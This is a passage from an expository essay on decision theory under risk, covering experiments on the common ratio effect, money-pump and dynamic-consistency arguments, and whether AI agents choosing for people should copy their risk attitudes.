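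Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, tested both replies as part of a larger study with more than 4,000 participants. Kirby Nielsen, who ran the 2022 experiment with Rehbeck, is a co-author. In their data, people who made no mistakes in the quiz showed slightly stronger risk aversion and common ratio effects in real lotteries, which one would not expect if inattention caused the effects. Mistakes in the quiz also predicted later misunderstandings, even though everyone had received corrections.

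### Three methods with three verdicts

Bernheim and colleagues call a choice improvable if someone who had the same information, fully understood the person's aims and could pursue them perfectly would have chosen differently. They compared three ways of finding such choices. In one of their problems, people choose between 23 dollars for certain and an 80 percent chance of 30 dollars. The scaled-down version divides both chances by five, so people choose between a 20 percent chance of 23 dollars and a 16 percent chance of 30. They measure the common ratio effect as the drop, in percentage points, in the share of people who choose the safer option in the scaled-down version.

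The first method checks whether people understand the options. Participants filled in the chance and the payment for each colour of ticket. In the second, people rate their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100. The third is Oprea's comparison with risk-free tasks, in which the 80 percent chance of 30 dollars becomes a certain payment of 0.8 × 30, or 24 dollars.

| Method | Size of the common ratio effect | What the method implies |
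|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 15 points with correct descriptions, 8 with incorrect ones | misunderstanding does not explain the effect |
| Confidence | 19 points at confidence of 50 or more, −15 below 50 | people who *lack* the effect are making the mistake |
| Risk-free comparison | 17 points with risk, 14 without | the effect is a mistake |

An AI could therefore tell the woman that her choices were sound or that they were mistaken, depending on which of the three methods its designers used. Bernheim and colleagues found faults in all three.

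Checking whether people understand the options misses too many mistakes. In the risk-free tasks, where the right answer is known, a quarter of the wrong choices were made by people who described the options perfectly.

People use the word "confidence" for different things. Someone who takes a gamble may have little confidence that she will win but be certain that she wants to take it. In a further experiment, 600 participants rated eight possible reasons for being less than fully confident. For half of the risky choices, a top-rated reason was that the chosen option might turn out badly. Reasons that suggested a poor decision, such as not having understood the options or having used a doubtful shortcut, were top-rated for only 22 percent of the choices.

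The risk-free comparison depends on whether people see that the risk has gone. Bernheim and colleagues tried several ways of making this clearer:

| Participants | Common ratio effect with risk | The same pattern without risk |
|---|---|---|
| Described the options after all their choices | 17 points | 14 points |
| Described the options before each choice | 15 points | 6 points |
| Saw a reminder that the task involved no risk | 14 points | 8 points |
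| Oprea's format, some mistakes in the quiz | 10 points | 4 points |
| Oprea's format, no mistakes in the quiz | 16 points | 0 points |

When participants described the options before choosing, the experimenters could also identify the risk-free tasks that participants had misread as risky. The common ratio effect was 23 points in those tasks and 4 points in the other risk-free tasks. The effect is thus largely absent when people know that they face no risk, but persists when they face some.

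Part of what remains may come from people's doubts about their own arithmetic. In another experiment, one option's payment was shown as a number and the other's as a formula. People tended to avoid the option with the formula, even when they had worked it out. When the second option paid more, 93 percent chose it if the formula was for the first option, but 84 percent did if the formula was for the second. Someone who fears she has miscalculated does face a kind of risk, so her caution doesn't necessarily mean that her choices between real lotteries are wrong.

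These results remove the strongest reason for treating the common ratio effect as faulty calculation, but they do not establish that it is a considered preference. Some of the effect in the risky tasks could be noise, since errors can produce the same pattern. Bernheim and colleagues also stress that a choice may pass all their tests and still be open to improvement. In Oprea's format, people also made many errors that did not produce the pattern. Among participants who had made mistakes in the quiz, 34 percent of the risk-free choices were wrong.

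### What an AI could infer about one person

The reconsideration experiments give the AI very different starting points. The table counts all violations, including those the experimenters could not classify. The Bonn figures are based on the 95 people who violated branch independence.

| Experiment | Changed choices to fit the axiom | Kept violating and declined the axiom | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
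| Nielsen and Rehbeck, independence, laboratory | 34% | 16% | 50% |
| Nielsen and Rehbeck, independence, online | 31% | 24% | 45% |
| Herweg and colleagues, branch independence | 6% | 61% | 33% |

The first two rows cover only people who had accepted the axiom beforehand. Herweg and colleagues leave 37 percent of violations unclassified across all four axioms. They leave about 55 percent of people unclassified, because many participants treated one violation as a mistake and another as intentional, or gave an unclear answer about at least one axiom. Students in Benjamin and colleagues' study left 54 percent of their inconsistent pairs unrevised, but that figure combines students who defended the difference with students who merely let it stand. Humphrey and Kruse could classify everyone by their final choices, but a changed choice doesn't show whether the person regards the earlier one as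 an error. Bernheim and colleagues assess choices and do not sort people into types.

If the AI knows only that the woman takes A and D, it cannot tell whether she would call this a mistake. It might estimate the chance that she would change a choice to fit the axiom as a third or as one in sixteen, depending on which experiment it relied on. Even a precise average would be a poor reason to overrule her, and the AI can ask her instead.

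How the AI asks a person whether her choices were a mistake will affect her answer. It should show her the problems both as plain lists and as numbered lottery tickets, and give her Savage's argument together with Allais's. It should check that she can say what each option pays and how likely each payment is. If she says she is unsure, it should find out whether she doubts that she chose well or only that she will win. It should then let her change either choice, and ask again some weeks later.

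If she changes one of her choices, the AI learns which one, and so whether to be more cautious or bolder on her behalf. If she understands both arguments, declines the axiom and keeps A and D, these methods can provide no better evidence that she means it. But she may accept the axiom and keep both choices anyway, as people did in nearly half of the laboratory conflicts over independence. The AI then has no basis for calling either choice the error, and she may just be tired. In a version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment that charged people a dollar to choose for themselves, participants left 33 percent of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity to revise and 65 percent at the last.

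## Do these attitudes defeat themselves over a sequence of choices?

Suppose the woman understands both Savage's argument and Allais's and still chooses A and D. So far she has made each choice once, before the draw. A new difficulty arises if she gets news partway through and can choose again. She may then abandon the plan she preferred, even though she had allowed for everything that has happened.

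### The plan she abandons

Take the version of her who gives a probability p the weight p², and whose utilities for nothing, 1 million and 5 million are 0, 1 and 2. Before the draw, the certain million (A) is worth 1 to her and the gamble (B) 0.9901, so she plans to take the million. Now suppose that somebody draws a ticket, tells her only whether its number is above 11, and lets her choose after that. If the number is above 11, she gets a million either way. If it is 11 or lower, she must choose between a million and Q, which offers ten chances in eleven of 5 million. The million is still worth 1, but Q is worth

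(10/11)² × 2 ≈ 1.65,

so she takes Q. She has gambled in the only case where her choice made a difference, which means that she has ended up with B.

Her tastes haven't changed, but the weights she gives the outcomes have. Before the draw, the chance of winning the extra 4 million was 10 percent, and she gave it a weight of 1 percent. After the news, the chance is 10 in 11, and she gives it a weight of 83 percent. The weight on the risk of losing the million has grown much less, from about 2 percent to 17 percent.

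If she foresees this, she will pay to prevent it. Suppose her utility is linear in money between $0 and $1 million. Then $990,100 for certain is worth exactly as much to her as B, so she would pay up to $9,900 to anyone who could bind her to her plan or keep the news from her.

Her preference can also shift towards caution, as in the common ratio choices about her savings. Suppose a preliminary draw leaves her with nothing three times in four, and otherwise lets her choose between a certain 3,000 dollars and an 80 percent chance of 4,000. Before the draw, this amounts to choosing between a 25 percent chance of 3,000 dollars and a 20 percent chance of 4,000, so someone with the weights that Tversky and Kahneman estimated plans to gamble. Once she is through the draw, she wants the certain sum.

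### Hammond's theorem

In 1988, the economist Peter Hammond based a general argument for expected utility on cases like these. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, restates the premises, which concern a rule for behaviour in decision trees. These are diagrams in which each branching point is either a choice or a chance event.

- Unrestricted domain: the rule covers every finite decision tree, however artificial.
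- Consistency in subtrees: at any point, the rule recommends what it would recommend if the rest of the tree were the whole problem.
- Consequentialism: if two trees make the same lotteries available, the rule leads to the same lotteries in both, whatever the order of choices and chance events.

Hammond proves that behaviour satisfying all three conditions fits a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries that obeys independence. If the behaviour also varies continuously with the probabilities, it maximizes expected utility.

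The woman cannot meet these conditions. The available lotteries are A and B whether she chooses before or after the news. Consistency requires her to take Q after the news, which gives her B. By consequentialism, she must then also take B before the draw, but she prefers A.

Hammond regards consistency as almost a tautology, because a person who reaches a later point faces only what remains of the decision problem. Consequentialism demands less than it seems to, because Hammond would let the outcomes include anything that matters, even whether the person kept a resolution. He accepts that this can make consequentialism a tautology too, and that it has content only once someone decides what counts as a consequence.

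A later version of the argument, Hammond's *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022), starts from the idea that a rational person avoids results she could have known she would regret. These come from mistakes that were visible in advance, like buying the overpriced car radio in Savage's example. Bad luck doesn't count, nor does the painful feeling of regret that Loomes and Sugden studied. The argument rules out Ellsberg's choices as well as Allais's.

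Both versions leave open which preference the woman should give up, so an AI that accepted the theorem would still have to decide whether to make her choices bolder or more cautious.

### Refusing free information

Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, gives a different argument that doesn't rely on Hammond's consequentialism. Here the woman can decide whether to hear the news before she chooses. She knows that she will end up with B if she hears it and can have A if she doesn't, so she turns down free information. Wakker shows that anyone who violates independence will do this in some situation, whereas someone who maximizes expected utility never will.

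The argument assumes that she can rank all lotteries without cycles. She must also foresee her later choice, make it according to her preferences at that time, and be unable to commit to it in advance. The news may change only her probabilities, so it must not upset her, alter what she wants, or make the problem more pleasant to think about. Wakker does not assume that she approves in advance of what she will later choose. That assumption is more or less equivalent to independence, and Wakker says that relying on it would have left the argument with no force.

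Wakker concedes that the argument can look circular, since one could respond to any violation of independence by insisting that the news must have changed something else. *Perfect* information, however, never harms a person who respects a weak form of dominance, according to *The value of perfect information in nonlinear utility theory* (1991). The woman would refuse to hear whether the ticket's number is above 11, but she would be glad to hear the number itself, because she could then take the million on ticket 1 and the 5 million on tickets 2 to 11, a prospect worth 1.01 to her. This result is some comfort, although news about investments is nearly always partial.

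### Paying for what she already has

Yudkowsky's argument about pennies is the simplest kind of money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone paying for what she could have had free. The woman starts with B and pays a penny to swap it for A. If the ticket is 11 or lower, she pays another penny to swap the million for Q. She has then paid two pennies to end up where she began. This works only on someone who accepts each offer without thinking about the next.

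Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a pump that works even on people who think ahead and know the whole scheme. In the woman's case, she starts with the certain million, and a trader offers to go away for 5,000 dollars. If she refuses and the ticket is 11 or lower, he will offer her Q in exchange for the million. She knows she would accept, so refusing to pay amounts to taking B, worth 0.9901, while paying leaves her with a certain 995,000 dollars, worth 0.995. She therefore pays, although she could have kept the whole million by refusing both offers.

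To conclude that her preferences are irrational, Gustafsson needs these premises:

- She predicts her later choices and takes them into account, at least as long as she has made no irrational choice on the way.
- If she prefers one lottery to another, she would give up some small amount to get it.
- Whether a choice is rational depends only on what she can still reach from that point.
- A rational person who knows the whole scheme does not pay for something she could keep free by refusing every offer.
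- If some possible situation forces a person with certain preferences to do something irrational, those preferences are irrational everywhere.
- The scheme is possible.

This is an odd sort of exploitation, because the trader threatens to offer her a gamble she would like. One could say that she spends the 5,000 dollars sensibly. Gustafsson agrees that paying seems rational given her preferences, but he objects to the preferences themselves, because they are the only reason she has to pay to be sure of keeping the million.

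Another of Gustafsson's pumps works against anyone who prefers A to B and D to C, whatever she would do partway through the draw. Suppose a coin toss will give her B on heads and C on tails. After the toss, she would pay a small fee to swap B for A or C for D. Before the toss, though, the two swaps together don't change her chances, which are 50 percent for 1 million, 5 percent for 5 million and 45 percent for nothing. She will therefore pay a slightly smaller fee in advance to get rid of both offers. This pump needs one more premise, that a lottery becomes worse if every outcome gets worse and the chances stay the same. Even a very cautious person can accept that. With Raiffa's coin, the same scheme works against someone who makes Ellsberg's choices.

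### Choosing with foresight

The woman can respond to these arguments in several ways. In the table's example, she hears that the ticket is 11 or lower unless she has paid to avoid the choice.

| How she chooses | Before the draw | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| Without looking ahead | plans to keep the million | takes Q |
| With foresight | pays up to 9,900 dollars to be bound | has no choice left to make |
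| By keeping to her plan | plans to keep the million | wants Q, keeps the million |
| By counting risks already run | plans to keep the million | wants the million, keeps it |

A person with foresight rules out any plan she knows she would abandon and chooses the best of the rest. Economists call this sophisticated choice or consistent planning, and they usually describe it as a game between a person's successive selves. Siniscalchi (2011), in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, shows that assumptions about one person's preferences over decision trees can completely characterize consistent planning, without assuming multiple selves.

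In the example, foresight costs the woman at most 9,900 dollars, because at that price paying is no better for her than B. That loss is tolerable, but defenders of foresight have a harder time explaining why someone whose tastes never change should need protection from her own later choice. They have to say that the order of events can matter to a rational person even when the available lotteries are the same.

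Hill (2020) thinks that the usual principle of dynamic consistency misstates what consistency requires, and that a better version removes the conflict with theories other than expected utility. It compares her plan with her later choices only in the contingencies she has in mind when she plans. If she expects to hear about the ticket, she should plan for that event and intend to take Q from the start. If she never thought of it, taking Q doesn't break any plan she made. On this version she is not inconsistent, but whether she chooses A or B still depends on whether she expects an announcement.

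Buchak's theory faces the same objections. Briggs raises two of them in *Risk*, using the same squared weights: people who follow the theory can end up paying to change their minds and avoiding information. Buchak maintains that the arguments from Briggs and the philosopher Richard Pettigrew fail, but grants that they reveal some of the theory's drawbacks. The theory does have an answer to the reversal. An attitude to risk concerns the spread of a whole gamble, and the news replaces one gamble with another, so a person can prefer the million before the news and Q after it without changing their attitude to risk.

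Briggs also objects that the theory deprives people of a valuable way to simplify decisions. Someone who maximizes expected utility can work out what Q is worth and replace it with a sure sum of that value. If the woman does this inside B, she gets an 89 percent chance of 1 million and an 11 percent chance of a sum with utility 1.65. This simplified gamble is worth 1 + 0.11² × 0.65, or about 1.008, so she would prefer it to A. But B itself is worth only 0.9901. An AI working with her weights can't evaluate one part of her finances and use the answer in the next calculation. It has to consider all the possible results at once, which is rarely practical.

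### Keeping to the plan

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the philosopher Edward McClennen defends resolute choice: carrying out the plan that was best at the start even if one would no longer choose it. If the woman is resolute, she keeps the million when she hears that the ticket is 11 or lower, even though she would then rather have Q. She gets A without paying anybody and has no reason to fear the news.

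She has difficulty explaining the choice when she makes it. She can say that people who keep their plans do better by their own original ranking. Gustafsson replies that this was only a reason to adopt the plan. Once she wants Q, keeping the million no longer serves her ends, and departing from the plan would not give her the lottery she was trying to avoid.

Adopting the plan might change what she wants, so that she no longer prefers Q. Gustafsson treats this as conceding the argument, because if she has to change her preferences to escape the pump, something was wrong with them. The plan might instead make her unable to take Q, but people can usually break their plans, and a plan she could not break would be an extra option that the original problem did not include.

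She might instead care about keeping her word to herself, in which case the outcome should include whether she kept it. For this to work in the example, keeping the plan must be worth more than 0.65 to her, or nearly two thirds as much as the first million. Gustafsson doubts that it is rational to value a plan for its own sake, since her reasons for making it are in the past. That seems too quick, because people do value being reliable, and a person who always drops her plans loses a good deal over a lifetime. But it is much less plausible that she values keeping her plan in a single draw at hundreds of thousands of dollars.

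Gustafsson's case against resolute choice depends on the premise that only the outcomes an agent can still reach bear on what she should do. Resolute choosers reject that premise, so the money pump alone does not refute them. They still have to explain why a plan should bind someone who now wants something else.

### Counting the risks already run

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, removes the conflict at the later moment. Machina treats a risk that a person has already run as used up but still relevant to her preferences. When the woman hears that the ticket is 11 or lower, she still counts the 89 tickets on which she would have had a million. She compares the whole of A with the whole of B, 1 against 0.9901, and she *wants* to keep the million. *Nash Equilibrium with Non-Expected Utility* explains that, on this view, later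 preferences come from the earlier ones by holding fixed the risks already borne, so the two never conflict.

Nobody can pump her in this case, and she needs no willpower. But suppose she hears the same announcement in Allais's other problem, where tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing. She compares C (0.0121) with D (0.0200) and takes Q. Her options at the moment of choice are the same in both problems, yet she keeps the million if tickets 12 to 100 would have paid a million, and gambles if they would have paid nothing.

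Choices about fairness make this seem less strange. Bradley and Stefánsson point out in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that plans can conflict with later preferences there too. In their example, a hospital has one kidney and tosses a coin to decide whether Ann or Bob gets it. If Bob wins, a hospital that considered only what could still happen would face the same choice between giving him the kidney and tossing for it, and would toss again. To stop after one toss, it has to count the chance Ann has already had.

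Hammond, like Koch and colleagues, would answer by including that chance in the description of the outcome. If we likewise described the woman's million as "a million, when I would have had a million anyway", Machina's reply would become the view that regret and similar feelings belong in the outcomes. If she has no such feelings, she needs another reason to let the 89 tickets affect her choice.

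She also has to decide how far back to look. Suppose the draw was last week and somebody offers her a choice between a million and Q today. She will take Q if she treats the offer as new, but keep the million if she treats it as the end of last week's gamble. An AI using Machina's rule would need a record of the risks she has run and a way to tell which of them belong to the current decision.

### When an AI carries out the plan

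Suppose an AI knows the woman's utilities and weights, and at every step it recalculates her best option from scratch without looking ahead. It would pay a penny for A and another for Q, and an automated trader could do that many times a day. The AI therefore needs a policy about plans as well as knowledge of her attitude to risk.

An AI can commit itself more easily than the woman can. At the start, she can give it an irrevocable instruction to keep the million whatever the ticket turns out to be. She then gets A without willpower or paying 9,900 dollars. This also weakens the objection that a person who plans can still do otherwise, because software can lose that ability. Gustafsson would answer that such binding is an added option, and that the money pump returns whenever binding costs too much. For the woman, that means more than 9,900 dollars, and giving an AI an instruction usually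 costs far less.

The drawback is that if the ticket is 11 or lower, the AI keeps a million for her when she would rather have Q, which she now values at 1.65. If she tells it to switch and it obeys, the plan was never binding, and the AI should have expected to end up with B. If it refuses, it defies a clear instruction from a principal who understands the odds and has made no error. The savings case is worse. An AI that held her to her plan there would turn down a certain $3,000 for an 80 percent chance of $4,000, and one time in five she would get nothing after asking it to stop.

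The AI could prevent the argument by not telling her about the draw, but it should ask her first, as it should before hiding a rejected offer to spare her regret.

In Homer's story, Odysseus knows what the Sirens' song will make him want, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and ignore him when he begs for release. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations* (2026) uses the story to introduce decision trees that grow in ways nobody could have modelled fully in advance. The woman's plan could meet the same kind of surprise. It allows for an announcement about the ticket, but she may also learn that she needs 3 million dollars for an operation. If she asks to switch for that reason, it is not the reversal she wanted to prevent.

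When a person asks to change her plan, the AI can sometimes tell whether she expected to want the change. Before the draw, it can work out what she would want after each foreseeable piece of news if her utilities and weights stayed the same. If she later asks for exactly that, she knew when she made the plan that she would want it. If she asks for something else, something has probably happened that the plan didn't cover, and the AI should let her reconsider.

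Even when the news is foreseeable, she may prefer A now and still want to be free to change her mind. The AI should describe the reversal to her in advance, explain what it would refuse to do for her if she were held to A, and ask whether she wants that. Unless she says yes, it should follow her later instruction and plan on the assumption that she will give it.

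## Should an agent adopt the risk attitude of the person it acts for?

An AI could know the woman's outcome utility, her probability weights and how she wants it to treat her plans, and still need a rule for choosing on her behalf. It could follow any of these policies:

- copy her whole attitude to risk
- maximize the expected value of her outcome utility
- copy her attitude within limits
- explain a few standard attitudes and let her pick one.

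If she obeyed expected utility theory, the first two policies would always lead to the same choice. If she takes A and D, the choice of policy can determine her income in old age.

### One pension, four policies

Suppose the AI must put her pension into one of three funds. The safe fund pays 20,000 dollars a year for certain. The mixed fund has an even chance of paying 18,000 or 25,000, and the stock fund has an even chance of paying 12,000 or 34,000. For simplicity, let her outcome utility be the number of dollars. She again gives a probability p the weight p², so an even chance of a higher income gets a weight of a quarter. The mixed fund is therefore worth 18,000 + 0.25 × 7,000 = 19,750 dollars to her. For the policy with limits, suppose the designer requires an even chance of something better to get a weight of at least a third.

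| Policy | Safe fund | Mixed fund | Stock fund | The AI buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy her attitude | 20,000 | 19,750 | 17,500 | safe |
| Maximize expected outcome utility | 20,000 | 21,500 | 23,000 | stock |
| Copy within limits | 20,000 | 20,333 | 19,333 | mixed |
| Let her pick after an explanation | – | – | – | whichever she picks |

An agent that copies her risk attitude buys the fund she would have bought, which costs her 3,000 dollars a year on average. An agent that maximizes expected outcome utility gives her a 50% chance of ending up with 12,000 dollars a year, a risk she would have refused. An agent that copies her attitude only within a limit buys a fund that is neither her favourite nor the one with the highest average, and its designer has to justify the figure of one third, which doesn't follow from any theorem.

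Limiting how far an agent adopts a person's risk attitude seems more reasonable when the person overweights small chances. Suppose a fourth fund has a 10 percent chance of paying 100,000 dollars a year and a 90 percent chance of paying 5,000. Its average payment is 14,500 dollars, the lowest of the four, but a person with the same utility and the probability weights that Tversky and Kahneman estimated would value it at about 22,700 dollars, more than any of the others. An AI that copied this attitude would put the whole pension into a fund that will probably pay only 5,000 dollars a year.

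In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), Thoma asks whether someone choosing for another person may use any reasonable attitude to risk, must use one particular attitude, or must defer to that person's attitude. Copying the person's attitude defers to them, while maximizing expected outcome utility requires the same attitude for everyone. The other two policies let the designer decide which attitudes are reasonable and leave the rest to the person.

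### Stand-in or tool

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two relationships an AI could have with its user. As a proxy, it represents her and should act as she would, as the executor of an estate should. As an off-the-shelf tool, it exists to get good results. In that case, developers set its attitude to risk or keep it within a range, and users choose among tools with published records.

Which relationship suits her depends partly on why her caution matters to her. Suppose a financial adviser secretly stakes her savings on a very risky bet, and it pays slightly more than a safe investment would have. If her caution is only a strategy for getting money, she has lost nothing, but if she minds the risk itself, the adviser has harmed her even though she is richer. Clatterbuck and colleagues think an AI is free to use a better strategy than hers if her caution is only a strategy, but must adopt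 her attitude to risk if she minds the risk itself. They add, rightly, that even someone who sees her caution as a strategy may object to having another one imposed on her.

To represent someone faithfully, an AI also needs to know which of her attitudes to risk to copy. She may be cautious about both each month's returns and being poor at seventy. If the AI avoids risk every month, she will almost certainly retire with less money.

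Developers have many options between a pure proxy and a tool with one fixed attitude. They could start everyone from a default and adjust it partway towards each user, or fix a more cautious attitude for large sums than for restaurant bookings. They could also start from the average for a user's sex or age. Some studies find women more cautious than men on average, but an AI that gave a woman a smaller expected pension because of her sex would be treating her unfairly.

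Whatever the arrangement, Clatterbuck and colleagues hold developers partly responsible for what the AI does. Developers owe users a duty of care, a duty to take reasonable precautions against harm they can foresee. A driver is reckless if he knows his brakes are bad and negligent if he never has them checked. Similarly, a developer should test how an AI performs with different attitudes to risk before selling it, and should publish the results. For a travel assistant, the results would be the share of flights missed and the hours spent in airports. American workplace pension plans already must show their returns over one, five and ten years beside those of a market index.

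Users also need time to act on what they learn. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after alerting its human supervisor 0.2 seconds before the impact. An AI that asks the woman to approve a trade just before the deadline shifts the blame to her without giving her a real choice.

Clatterbuck and colleagues favour the tool. Their model is the short menu that pension savers already get, such as three portfolios from the broker Charles Schwab:

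| | Conservative | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in stocks | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| What 10,000 dollars in 1970 would have become by 2014 | 389,519 | 676,126 | 892,028 |
| Largest loss | 14.0% | 32.3% | 44.4% |

She can compare these without knowing what a weighting function is. The menu also limits her choice, since it offers no portfolio of only stocks or only bonds.

### Asking her or watching her choose

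One argument for the tool is that developers cannot measure one person's attitude to risk well enough to build a good proxy. Clatterbuck and colleagues distrust the usual method in economics, which is to ask people to choose between hypothetical lotteries. Charles Holt and Susan Laury found that people were more cautious when the money was real, and concluded that even the ranking of people from most to least cautious changes with how they are asked.

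Clatterbuck and colleagues think plain questions do better. Thomas Dohmen and colleagues asked about 22,000 Germans how willing they were to take risks in general. The answers were a fairly reliable measure of people's overall willingness, and they fitted with reports of smoking and traffic offences and with choices for real money. A single underlying trait explained about 60 percent of the variation between people's answers about driving, health, money and other areas, so someone could still be relaxed about catching flights and nervous about her pension. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a score from 0 to 10 and adjusting it for each kind of decision using her track record, such as what she has bought and sold in a trading app.

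Such a score can help match her with one of three portfolios, but it is too coarse for copying her whole attitude, because the AI cannot infer from it whether she takes A and D.

An agent has some reason to be wary of a person's own description of her preferences. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 American adults choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI that would choose for them. One copy of the AI saw only a person's choices and predicted 74 percent of her later choices. Another saw only her instructions and predicted 71 percent, which a copy shown just two choices could match. The advantage of choices over instructions was largest among people who often showed Allais-type patterns. Instructions generated by an AI predicted about as well as the choices did, so the gap came mostly from people's difficulty in putting their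 preferences into words.

This doesn't refute Clatterbuck and colleagues. The later problems closely resembled the earlier ones, which favours lottery choices, and nobody tested a score from 0 to 10 or predicted anything like a pension decision. A more worrying result for the policy of letting her pick is that people who had to hand their decisions to one of the two copies chose the more accurate one only about half the time.

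### When nobody knows her attitude

Sometimes an AI must choose for a person whose attitude to risk it doesn't know. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that we should then assume the most cautious attitude that is reasonable. For example, if it is reasonable to give an even chance of the better outcome a weight of only one quarter, the AI should put a stranger's pension in the safe fund.

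Buchak supports the rule with the example of a carpool driver who finds that the rear seat belts are broken. The driver needs every passenger's permission to drive without fixing them. But the driver can have them repaired and arrive late without asking anyone, even if all the passengers would have preferred to go without belts.

Clatterbuck and colleagues answer that the rule counts exposure to losses but not the loss of a chance to gain. The stranger gives up $3,000 a year on average and may well complain about it. Treating that complaint as weaker than a complaint about losing money already assumes a good deal of caution. The seat belt example may not show much about attitudes to risk, because it weighs a possible death against a few minutes' delay, and someone who maximized expected utility would repair the belts too.

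Hecht (2021) argues in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices* that it is sometimes permissible to take *more* risk for another person than expected utility recommends. The chooser needs a justification that the person could accept however the gamble turns out. Such a justification is easier to find when every option is bad, as might be the case when a surgeon considers a dangerous operation on a dying patient.

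The rule becomes harder to defend when the AI chooses for several people with different attitudes. Buchak infers that the AI should then follow the most cautious reasonable person among them. *What we together risk* (2021), a philosophy blog post, considers a similar principle, that the more cautious person's choice must always win. It describes a climbing party in which one member decided on everyone's behalf to go on. The author would have thought this wrong even if they had all reached the summit safely, but still rejects the principle.

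Buchak also applies the rule to distributing benefits across a society. She argues that we should choose as if we had an equal chance of being anyone, with the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, calls the assumptions behind this argument untenable. Nebel, in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism*, objects that the method can go against what everyone affected prefers.

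For example, two clients might both use the squared weights. Under one plan, the first client gets an even chance of a million dollars (utility 1) or nothing, and the second gets a sure sum with a utility of 0.25. Each client values their own prospect at 0.25. Under the other plan, each gets a sure sum with a utility of 0.24, so both prefer the first plan. But for somebody who might turn out to be either client, the first plan is a coin toss between the gamble and the sure sum, and under squared weights that coin toss is worth only about 0.19. The other plan is still worth 0.24, so the method picks it even though both clients prefer the first.

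*Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long run future* reports an argument by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew that, when the rule covers future generations, it pushes people who judge acts by their consequences towards preferring early human extinction, because survival carries such serious risks. The safe fund may still be right for one stranger who has stated no preference, but Pettigrew's conclusion suggests that caution for an individual and caution for a population need separate justifications. In a 2026 talk, however, Buchak closely tied risky choices for one person to the distribution of benefits among many.

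People who act for others are an imperfect model for any of these rules. Official guidance expects those who make medical decisions for a patient to follow the patient's wishes. But according to *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), a study of AI agents in planning for future medical care, they often reinterpret or override those wishes under stress or conflict. An AI might follow a patient's wishes more faithfully than a worried relative would, but that would help only if it had understood them.

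### One user or thousands of copies

A company that releases an AI decides for thousands of people at once, and this changes which attitude to risk looks reasonable. Many people would refuse a single coin toss that wins 200 dollars or loses 100. Over 100 independent tosses, though, a player loses money overall only by winning 33 times or fewer, which has about a 0.04 percent chance of happening.

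Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, uses cases like this to raise the moral proxy problem. An artificial agent that cannot bear moral responsibility acts for a human, but it is often unclear for whom. It could act for the individual who would otherwise have made the choice, such as the owner of a car, or for those who control many copies of the agent, such as the designer or a regulator.

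Thoma's main example is an automated rescue centre that can send its team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team is certain to save one person. At the second, it is equally likely to save three people or nobody. Going to the second saves more people on average, 1.5 against 1, but a human coordinator facing this choice once could reasonably choose the first to be sure of saving someone. A designer, however, settles the choice for every centre that uses the system, and from that position caution looks unreasonable. Over 100 such emergencies, the cautious policy saves 100 people. The bold one saves 150 on average, and the chance that it saves fewer than 100 is again about 0.04 percent.

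In a second example, a self-driving car that stays in its lane has a 0.3 percent chance of killing a pedestrian who may stumble into the road. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1 percent chance of killing two people in another car. One driver might stay in the lane to rule out killing two people. Over 100,000 such encounters, staying would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200.

If everyone agreed on a common policy, that would avoid the problem, but in Thoma's examples a cautious user has no reason of her own to agree. The outcomes are independent, so her own odds stay the same when every other copy takes the gamble. Drivers, by contrast, gain from agreeing on which side of the road to use because their choices affect one another.

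Thoma finds drawbacks either way. If the AI acts for its user, it respects reasonable disagreement about risk, and the user doesn't have to live with a tragedy caused by a choice they would never have made. But the designer knowingly accepts a worse total outcome. If the AI acts for the designer, the total outcome is better, but a company or government now controls choices that individuals used to make. Sharing responsibility doesn't solve the problem. Owners could fairly object to being blamed for a bold choice that makes sense only across thousands of cars, and designers could object to being blamed for the extra deaths that individual caution causes.

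Designers usually settle this question without discussing it, by training an AI to maximize the expected value of some numerical measure of success. Thoma points out that this makes the AI risk-neutral in whatever it pursues, an attitude that is easiest to justify from the designer's position.

How far the argument applies depends on who receives the winnings. Suppose first that the woman gets the results of all 100 tosses. With squared weights, she values one toss at −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25 dollars and refuses it, but she values the total of 100 tosses at about 4,150 dollars. An AI that applied her attitude to each toss separately would therefore refuse them all, while one that applied it to the total would accept them. For a run of small independent decisions, the AI should apply her attitude to the total, and so take gambles that she would decline one by one.

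Suppose instead that 100 different users like her are each offered one toss. The company can be nearly certain that the users would gain in total if they all accepted, but each would refuse, because she has an even chance of losing 100 dollars and the winners' gains would not compensate her. If the users agreed in advance to share the total equally, each would value her share at about 42 dollars and accept.

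The pension case is worse still, because the clients' outcomes are not independent. If 10,000 clients hold the stock fund and the market does badly, they all get 12,000 dollars a year. The designer therefore faces one very large gamble, and the figure of 0.04 percent does not apply. Thoma's argument requires independence, so it gives the designer no reason to buy stocks for everyone.

The rescue centre supports the designer's position more strongly, for a reason that doesn't depend on large numbers. Suppose four people may be in the two accidents and none of them knows which one. Each has a 1 in 4 chance of rescue if the centre always goes to the first accident, and a 3 in 8 chance if it always goes to the second. Each will either be rescued or die, so even the most cautious person should want the better chance.

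### Autonomy, welfare and other people

Most people think a doctor should not decide for a patient whether a few more years are worth a painful treatment. The same reasoning seems to apply to how much risk to take for those years, since that too is part of how the patient wants to live. In the pension case, this reasoning supports copying the woman's attitude to risk or letting her choose.

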